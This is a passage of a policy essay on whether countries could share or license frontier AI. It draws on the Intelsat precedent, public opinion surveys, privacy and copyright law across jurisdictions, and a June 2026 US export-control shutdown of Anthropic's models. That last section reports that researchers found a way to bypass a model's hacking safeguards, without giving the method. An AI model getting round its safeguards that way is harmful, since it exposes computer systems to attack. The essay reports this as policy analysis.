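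The United States needed another 12.5 points from other countries for fourteen kinds of major decision. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5, so at least one European country had to agree. But for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite, the requirement could fall to 8.5 points after sixty days. The three non-European allies were then enough, so Europe could delay these decisions but not prevent them. Any country could leave on three months' notice.

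The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The governments aimed to have permanent arrangements in force by 1 January 1970, but those took effect only in February 1973. The new treaty capped the American vote at 40% and moved management of the system away from COMSAT over the next six years. An interim AI treaty that favoured the United States might also overrun, and the project might build AGI before the treaty ended.

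#### A duty without a penalty

The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), also contained the rule meant to protect the monopoly. Before a member set up or used a separate international satellite system, it had to consult the others to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The member states then had six months to give their opinion, which was only a recommendation. Satellites solely for national security were exempt.

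In *Communication Breakdown?* (2005), the law professor Kenneth Katkin describes the rule as a power of veto, but thinks Intelsat probably could not have enforced it against a determined member. Intelsat never seriously tested this. It approved a Western European system, Eutelsat, in 1979, and soon afterwards approved systems for South-East Asia and the Arab countries.

#### The American decision of 1984

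Private American companies wanted to compete on the profitable transatlantic routes. Orion applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission in March 1983, and four others, including PanAmSat, had applied by the end of May 1984, according to the FCC decision on the website of JAXA, Japan's space agency. On 28 November 1984, Reagan's *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* (1984) declared separate systems "required in the national interest".

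By then the United States had only 24% of the votes on Intelsat's board, according to *The New Cable-TV Act*, an article from the time. In January 1985 all 108 other members supported a resolution urging members not to take part in separate systems between the United States and Europe. The FCC conditionally approved such systems that July, but protected Intelsat's main source of income by forbidding them to connect to the public telephone network. The FCC saw this as a compromise between the treaty and the benefits of competition, according to JAXA's copy of the decision. PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988.

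The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened the same year. Katkin reports that by 1996 cables carried three times as many ordinary telephone calls as satellites on overseas routes to and from the United States. By 2000 more than 200 commercial satellites were in high orbit, and Intelsat owned fewer than twenty of them. Intelsat's director general complained to Congress that the organization could not react to competitors while its decisions depended on negotiations among 143 members.

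Intelsat's members resolved in 1999 to turn it into a company. In March 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which threatened to shut Intelsat out of much of the American market if it did not privatise properly. Intelsat became a company in July 2001 (Musey 2002, *Dollars And Sense*), after what it counts as 37 years as an intergovernmental organisation. A small treaty body remained to protect service to poor countries. Private investors bought the satellites in 2005 for $5 billion.

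#### What held the monopoly together

For Intelsat's first fifteen years or so, nobody in the West could launch a competing satellite without an American rocket. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. The French had already wanted a European rocket, and this condition helped them win support for Ariane, which first flew in December 1979. In 1988 an Ariane launched PanAmSat's first satellite. The American restriction was meant to protect Intelsat's monopoly, but it had helped create the rocket that launched a competitor, much as chip controls are now bringing customers to Huawei.

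Most of Intelsat's owners were in a position to block its competitors. The White House's *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services*, a paper by economists in the Clinton administration, cites an estimate that in 86% of countries the same organisation, usually the state telephone monopoly, held the stake in Intelsat and decided who could connect to the national network. Intelsat paid its investors an average of 15.9% a year between 1973 and 1991, so these organisations profited from keeping competitors out.

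Better cables and cheaper ground stations would have ended Intelsat's monopoly sooner or later. But the American decision came four years before the first fibre-optic cable and the first private competitor. The United States, Intelsat's most powerful member, stopped supporting the monopoly before Intelsat had lost many customers, and the other members had no way to make it comply.

### How AI compares with both precedents

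| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Satellites, 1964 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led | US government | US government and AT&T, before any commercial service | Private companies with large sales |
| Hardest thing to copy | Plants for bomb material | Rockets | Advanced chips |
| Main rival | Soviet Union, already building a bomb | Soviet Union, with little need for a global system | China, less than a year behind |
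| Military use | The main purpose | Important, but in separate systems | Important, and hard to separate |
| What the US needed from allies | Uranium ore | Ground stations and radio frequencies | Chip factories, memory and lithography machines |

AI has some of Intelsat's advantages. It is mainly a commercial technology with high fixed costs, the United States leads, and other countries badly want access. Forethought's 2025 report argues that AI may suit a joint project even better than satellites did, because the benefits to share are much larger and the United States needs its allies more. That need also gives the allies more bargaining power. The 1964 talks were quick partly because the Europeans had no alternative, whereas the Dutch and the South Koreans could now hold out for better terms.

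The largest difference from Intelsat is that private companies already lead AI development. In 1962 AT&T had only an experimental satellite and a plan, so Congress could take the opportunity away before AT&T had a business to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic already have large sales, and investors have paid prices that assume far more growth. MacAskill would make such companies contractors, which is much easier than buying them. But a company that did not get the contract would need approval for its largest training runs from the project that hired its competitor, and its shareholders would demand compensation or an exemption. Intelsat's history suggests that companies in this position would also lobby for separate systems "in the national interest", with far more money than Orion and PanAmSat had.

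The 2025 report acknowledges that governments' small role in AI could make a joint project harder to set up and run. It predicts that this role will grow as training needs more money and electricity and as the military uses become clearer. The role probably will grow, but governments can become major customers and regulators of AI without taking over production.

Intelsat also worked because it did not restrict military satellites. Each member could build its own for national security, so joining did not weaken its defence. An AI project could not offer the same exemption, since a defence ministry that trained a frontier model would be doing what the project was meant to prevent. Governments would have to accept the kind of limit that they rejected for atomic energy in 1946, and compliance would be harder to verify. Acheson and Lilienthal wanted to ban private mines and plants so that any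 unauthorised one would be obvious, but data centres have thousands of legal uses, so inspectors would have to judge what the owners intended.

### Whether a crisis would change the politics

Supporters of a joint project can accept all this but reply that politics can change suddenly. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think binding cooperation on the most advanced AI is close to impossible at present, because the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspectors who want access to confidential weights and training methods. But they argue that a crisis, such as a financial crash caused by AI or the loss of control over a system, could make the risks of doing nothing too great to ignore. MacAskill gives a similar reason for working out a plan in such detail now.

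Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments had adopted treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another after them. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. Both crises produced common rules for an industry, but countries kept their own reactors and banks, and no single organisation gained the sole right to run them. Chatham House, which published the paper, observes that crises more often activate existing mechanisms than create new ones, and no international body currently builds AI. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend preparing treaty texts, emergency powers for AI safety institutes and ways to shut models down quickly. All of these would fit a system of national regulators at least as well as a monopoly.

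The two precedents suggest that the outcome depends on the kind of crisis. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the danger of nuclear weapons clear, and governments considered international ownership of the technology within a year, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree. Gagarin's flight harmed nobody, but it alarmed the Americans because a rival was ahead, and it led to Intelsat, a successful international project that the Soviet Union did not join. An AI accident that frightened the United States and China equally might lead them to cooperate, although shared danger did not produce an agreement in 1946. A sudden Chinese lead would more probably produce an American project with allies, like Intelsat, while China went on building its own models.

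## How countries differ on risk, privacy and data

Governments that shared a project, or accepted a common licence, would still answer to different voters and enforce different laws.

### What the public wants

Concern about AI is widespread, but its level varies by country. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries, using surveys from the first half of 2025 of 28,333 people outside the United States and two American samples of 3,605 and 5,023. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea. When Pew surveyed 3,488 Americans in June 2026, 52% were mainly concerned, up from 37% in 2021.

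Most people also want AI regulation. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Overall, 70% thought regulation necessary. The share ranged from 86% in Finland to 48% in India, the only country without a majority. Only 43% thought current rules adequate. International law was the most popular kind of regulation, with 76% in favour overall and at least 60% in every country.

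This result is weaker evidence of support for a joint licence than it seems. Of the same respondents, 83% knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country, so few of them can have had a particular international body in mind. The survey was also online, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, better educated city dwellers.

The answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In January 2026 Ipsos (2026) published a 21-country survey for Google in which people preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. This doesn't contradict the Melbourne result, since someone can want safety rules for AI without wanting to shield taxi firms or newspapers from it. Wording matters just as much in questions about trust. Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. An Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, summarised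 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), found that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate it responsibly, the lowest figure of any country. Both surveys put Indonesia at about 75%. Pew's figures ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India.

Trust in other countries' regulators matters more for a monopoly, because most of the world would live under a licence issued abroad. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, while EU companies build almost none. People mostly trusted the regulators of countries they already liked, so a diplomatic quarrel could change these figures quickly. The survey also predates the American cut-off of June 2026.

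Public opinion is a weak guide to what governments do. It matches policy in Finland, where people are the keenest on regulation and the EU's AI Act applies, and in India, where people are the least keen and there are few AI rules. But Congress has passed no general AI law, although half of Americans are mainly worried about AI. In another survey, reported by Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation would not go far enough, and 27% thought it would go too far. South Koreans are the least worried in Pew's survey, yet their parliament passed one of the world's first comprehensive AI laws in December 2024. The location of the leading companies probably explains American policy better than public opinion does.

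New laws do not necessarily reassure people. The share of Germans who thought AI rules were adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, while the EU was passing the AI Act. Public opinion may matter more as people care more about AI. GZERO Media (2026) reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

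### The law in six jurisdictions

A developer runs into legal differences as soon as it collects training data.

| | Training on personal data | Copyright in training material | Sending data abroad | State access to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Usually "legitimate interest", with a right to object | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Needs an adequacy decision or other safeguards | National police and intelligence laws, within limits set by European courts |
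| United States | No general federal rule; most state laws exempt public data | Courts decide case by case whether it is fair use | Mostly free, with limits on bulk sensitive data | Court orders cover data that American companies hold abroad |
| China | Consent, or reasonable use of public data | No express exception | Government assessment, standard contract or certification, depending on volume | Organisations must assist intelligence work |
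| Japan | A stated purpose; consent for sensitive data | Allowed unless it unreasonably harms the owner | Consent, an approved country or equivalent safeguards | Warrants and voluntary police requests |
| UK | Close to the EU | Exception for non-commercial research only | Close to the EU | Broad interception powers, with approval by judges |
| India | Consent, except for data people publish themselves | No express exception; officials have proposed compulsory royalties | Free unless the government restricts a country | The government can exempt its own agencies |

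The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since 2018, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, even data from public websites. A developer can't ask permission from everyone mentioned on the internet, so most rely on a basis called legitimate interest, which requires the developer to have a lawful purpose, need the data for it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. In December 2024 the European privacy authorities accepted that AI training can pass this test, depending on the case. They also said that a model can contain personal data, and that an authority could order a developer to delete a model trained unlawfully.

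The EU is now loosening these rules. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new article under which legitimate interest can justify using personal data to develop and run AI. People would keep the right to object. Training data could include sensitive data, such as health records, only incidentally. A developer that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

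The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states refused. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU's data protection supervisor had warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept". But Cornelißen points out that part of the idea survives in another article of the draft. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and sold the records, they would not count as personal data for a buyer who couldn't identify the patients. This could matter a great deal to developers that buy training data.

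The privacy group noyb's *AI* calls the member states' position "digital expropriation". The position is not yet law, because the European Parliament has to agree on its own before the institutions can negotiate. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) expects this in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

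China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is stricter than the EU's GDPR in one respect, because it doesn't accept a company's "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for using personal data. A developer needs consent or another specific ground, though it may make reasonable use of information that is already public unless the person refuses. Like the GDPR, the law applies to foreign companies that serve people in the country. Its highest fine is 5% of annual turnover, compared with 4% in the EU. The law restrains companies much more than it restrains the state. Its main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also the country's internet censor.

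In the United States, separate federal laws protect medical records, financial records and children's data, and about twenty states have broader privacy laws. A developer can therefore copy most public web pages without the kind of legal basis that European law requires. Regulators can still punish deception. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

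#### Copyright

Judges disagree about whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that the weights of Stability AI's image model were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, because the models could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. The Munich reasoning is more dangerous for a monopolist, because if the weights are a copy, a developer that trained its model lawfully elsewhere might still infringe copyright by bringing it to Germany.

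American courts have so far focused on how developers obtained their training material. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of millions of pirated ones. Anthropic settled the rest of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Japan has allowed most training on copyrighted works since 2019. The British government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's in December 2024, but dropped it as its preferred option in March 2026 after protests from artists.

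#### Transfers and state access

The EU's GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to allies as well as rivals. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many foreign technology companies for the whole EU, fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mainly because staff in China could view Europeans' data. In China, a company generally needs a government security assessment to send abroad the ordinary personal data of more than a million people in a year, but usually needs no approval for fewer than 100,000. The United States long left transfers almost unrestricted, but since April 2025 it has restricted sales of bulk sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries.

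Most of these differences are manageable because a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere. But one country's law on state access can require a company to disclose data that another country's law requires it to withhold. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a court can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the server is in Frankfurt. The GDPR does not recognise such an order unless it rests on an international agreement. China's privacy law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the government's permission.

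A monopoly would make this conflict worse. Today, a European ministry that fears American surveillance can use a French model or run an open-weight model on its own computers, with somewhat worse results. If one American project were the only source of frontier models, the ministry would have to do without them or send its questions to a company subject to American court orders.

### Italy's cases against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

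Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, was the first in the West to block a leading chatbot. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault exposed some ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment details, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about real people.

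The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian software developers who published their code on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around blocks. Evidently, people find ways around a ban on a popular service within days, even when the company cooperates.

OpenAI had resumed service in Italy by 28 April, after publishing a fuller privacy notice, asking users to confirm their age, and letting Europeans object to the use of their data for training. The Garante had told it to rely on consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis for training, and OpenAI chose legitimate interest. Although the dispute began over training data, OpenAI mostly had to change its website and did not have to retrain or delete a model.

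The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT without first establishing a legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. OpenAI has had its European headquarters in Dublin since early 2024, so Ireland's regulator now leads oversight of its more recent conduct.

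DeepSeek handled the Garante very differently. In January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The GDPR covers any company that offers a service, even a free one, to people in the EU, and Italians had been downloading the app. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop using Italians' data. It also objected that DeepSeek had no representative in the EU.

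The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but many people could still open the website. The order did not affect R1's weights, which DeepSeek had published ten days earlier and which any Italian company could run without sending data to China. DeepSeek was more cooperative with some other authorities. In South Korea, it suspended downloads in February 2025, appointed a local representative, changed its privacy policy and returned in April. Italy's consumer regulator closed a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its answers could be wrong.

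OpenAI probably cared more about its customers, future offices and possible fines across the EU than about Italy alone. The GDPR's maximum fine of 4% of worldwide turnover would be about $1.6 billion for OpenAI and $2.7 billion for Anthropic at their third-quarter revenue. DeepSeek, by contrast, had no European business that a regulator could easily fine. A licensing authority would likewise have the most power over developers that want to sell in its market.

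The Garante still acts against chatbots. It has fined the American company Character.AI €158,000 over its handling of personal data, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

### What a single licence would have to settle

The ChatGPT settlement worked because a developer can change a service country by country. It can translate notices, raise the minimum age, filter answers and store chats locally without altering the model. For example, OpenAI already lets business customers keep their data in Europe, Japan or India. A single licence could leave these matters to national law, along with cookies, breach reports and limits on advertising.

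Training is different because everyone gets the same weights. If one country forbids some of the data, the developer has to exclude it for the whole world, train a second model, or withdraw from that country. A second training run costs the same for a small country as for a large one, so usually only a large market can get the developer to comply rather than withdraw. A common licence would therefore have to specify which training data is lawful and whether members must accept a model that another member has approved.

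It would also have to say who can withdraw a model because of its training data. Suppose 30 countries each keep the power to order its deletion, and each has an independent 2% chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

Regulators influence one another. Two weeks after Italy blocked ChatGPT, the European privacy authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. A project that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on one model would find it hard to accept even a small risk of being ordered to destroy it. Its members would probably insist that a country could block the service on its own territory but not order anyone to destroy the weights.

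The licensing authority's inspectors may need logs of what users typed to investigate a cyberattack or a dangerous request, but European and Chinese law both restrict handing such data to foreign authorities. A treaty could solve this, because the GDPR allows such transfers when the order is based on an international agreement. The treaty would also have to limit what inspectors could pass on to their home countries' intelligence services, which would be much harder to negotiate.

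How far countries need to settle these disagreements depends on the kind of monopoly. Amodei's proposed licence does not cover privacy or copyright, so countries could adopt something like it and still disagree about training data. They would not have that freedom under a production monopoly. At present a country can block one chatbot and leave its citizens a dozen others, but blocking the only frontier developer would cut them off from the best AI. Regulators would then face strong pressure to give in, and the project would in effect decide privacy policy for its members.

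### Principles and commercial interests

Governments tend to describe all of these disputes as matters of principle. One test of this is whether money could settle them, and it could settle most of the dispute over copyright. Anthropic paid $3,000 a book, and Indian officials proposed in December 2025 that developers be allowed to train on any lawfully obtained work in return for compulsory royalties. Some artists would refuse at any price, but most of the argument is about how much developers should pay and to whom. A monopoly might make payment simpler, since there would be only one company to collect from.

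Few governments would accept payment to let a foreign intelligence service read their ministers' questions to an AI system. It is less clear whether payment could settle objections to training on sensitive data. Noyb objects that companies would take people's data without asking, and payment might partly answer that. But Gillespie and colleagues found that 86% of people would be more willing to trust an AI system if they could refuse to let it use their data, a higher share than for any other safeguard in the study. This suggests that people value the choice itself.

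The vote on the Digital Omnibus shows how easily outsiders can mistake commercial motives for concern about privacy. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position. Germany has a long tradition of strict privacy law, but its main complaint was that the text protected trade secrets too weakly, according to Cornelißen. Germany and France had also opposed the part of the Commission's proposal that privacy campaigners liked, which would have let people refuse tracking once in their browser instead of on every website. Rudl reports that both governments feared it would harm European business.

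American officials often see a commercial motive in European rules too. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. The suspicion is hard to test because Europe has so few frontier developers that it loses little by regulating them strictly, whatever its motive. The Omnibus is some evidence for it, since the EU began to relax its rules when it decided they were holding back its own companies. If the motive is mainly commercial, a joint project that gave Europeans shares and contracts would remove much of the disagreement, but not the dispute over surveillance.

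### Signs of convergence

Privacy laws have become much more alike across countries. The law professor Graham Greenleaf counted 172 countries with data privacy laws in early 2025, and many of those laws borrow from European models. Brazil's 2018 law follows the GDPR closely, and China's law borrows the GDPR's reach over foreign companies and its fines based on turnover. The law professor Anu Bradford, who calls the spread of European rules the "Brussels effect", argues that it is strongest when a company can't cheaply make a separate product for each market, as is the case with a large AI model.

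Regulators in different countries also reach similar settlements. In July 2024 Brazil's data authority stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the ban in August after Meta agreed to tell people about the training and make it easier to object. Meta had paused the same plan in the EU in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, and went ahead in May 2025 on similar terms. The EU is moving its rules closer to those of more permissive countries, so the common standard may end up looser than the GDPR.

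Adequacy decisions are the most formal sign of convergence. The European Commission examines another country's laws and, if they protect personal data to an "essentially equivalent" standard, lets data flow there as freely as within the EU. More than a dozen countries and territories have an adequacy decision, including Japan since 2019, South Korea since 2021 and Brazil since January 2026. In December 2025 the Commission renewed the UK's until 2031. These countries' laws still differ in detail, so governments evidently don't need identical rules to accept one another's. Neither China nor India has an adequacy decision.

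The decisions covering America have been the least stable. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first in 2015, after fifteen years, and the second in 2020, after four, both times because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. Both cases began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian who later founded noyb. A lower EU court upheld the third decision in September 2025, but it judged American law as it stood in 2023, before Trump removed most members of an American oversight board on which the arrangement partly relied. The French politician who brought the case has appealed. A joint project that sent Europeans' data to an American laboratory could be challenged in the same way, even if every government involved wanted it to continue.

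## What happened when the United States cut off two models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government sent the American laboratory Anthropic a letter that cut off everyone's access to its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models stayed offline for 18 days. The episode is the nearest thing so far to one country controlling the whole world's access to frontier AI.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

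In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which created the first federal review framework for frontier models, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that the order has national security agencies build a classified test of models' hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model", let the government examine it for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and help officials choose those partners.

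All of this is voluntary. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal website Just Security points out that Trump could not have imposed such a requirement in this order, because the order cites no statute that would allow one. The disclaimer covers only the order's own provisions, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using a different law ten days later.

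On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong protections against misuse for hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer protections, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards beforehand. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release.

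At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered a French engineer on a work visa in California, even one who worked for Anthropic.

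Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It could presumably have blocked foreign internet addresses, but an address does not reveal a user's citizenship or immigration status. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

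### Two accounts of the reason

Lutnick gave few details of the danger. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

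David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, which is that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that the government already knew about. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

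The government's motive is hard to judge because the two sides were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that no other department had needed to review it.

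### How the models came back

By Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restriction. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked, among other things, whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

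On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July.

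Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to provide staff for joint research, and computing power for the government's tests. It had good reason to settle quickly, since it had confidentially filed to list its shares weeks before. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

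### Whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports and takes effect without public consultation. He cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when a product might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

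Both powers apply only to exports. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", but a customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer. Rozenshtein identifies three things that Commerce might regard as the export.

| The export would be | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Anthropic's foreign employees | Customers never receive the weights |
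| Dangerous answers, such as code for a cyberattack | Foreigners who get such answers | Lutnick's letter did not specify any |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long treated remote access to software as outside its rules |

Lutnick's letter depends on the third theory, and the best argument against that theory is Commerce's own record. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 its export control bureau, BIS, advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this advice is still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

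Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away much of its technology, because a foreign developer can distil the model. The American accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Fable 5 makes this a serious argument. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal analogy weak. The deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model an export.

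Commerce could also fall back on the second theory. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some of Fable 5's answers might meet that definition if they helped someone build hacking tools. This would justify blocking those answers, but not preventing a Canadian from getting help with a contract.

The letter's worldwide scope is another weakness. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual basis for concern about hostile military intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreigner worldwide. The four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler answered in July that "is informed" letters do not need the usual interagency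 review. That may be true under the military intelligence regulation, but it is not obviously true under the Act.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued on 23 June and planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The government lifted the controls a week later. Courts usually dismiss a case once the restrictions it challenges have been lifted, though a plaintiff can argue that the government might impose them again.

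The government can therefore still use the legal theory, even though it is doubtful. A company that gets such a letter has hours to decide whether to risk prosecution, while a court needs at least days to consider an injunction. If a shutdown lasts two or three weeks, it may not matter much whether the government would eventually lose in court.

### What customers and competitors did

No customer had to go without AI, because Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. There is little public evidence on how many users changed supplier. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 144% in the second quarter, which included nearly all of the cut-off. The cut-off was too short, and Fable 5 too new, to show how much harm a longer one would do.

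Foreign organisations that defend computer networks had more to lose. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had held back allies' cyber capabilities. These organisations also waited longer than American ones, because the letter of 26 June restored Mythos 5 only for organisations in the United States. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still discussing its international partners with the government.

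RANE, a risk consultancy, predicted that restrictions like these would slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. This is plausible, but later events do not test it well. American companies did adopt more Chinese open-weight models in 2026, but the House chairs' November report attributed this to the models' price and quality. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, far too soon for the cut-off to have prompted its development.

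Anthropic tested whether competitors could already do what had alarmed the government. It gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws. The report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic names could reproduce this, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some outside experts also thought the problem "significantly overblown", according to Tech Brew.

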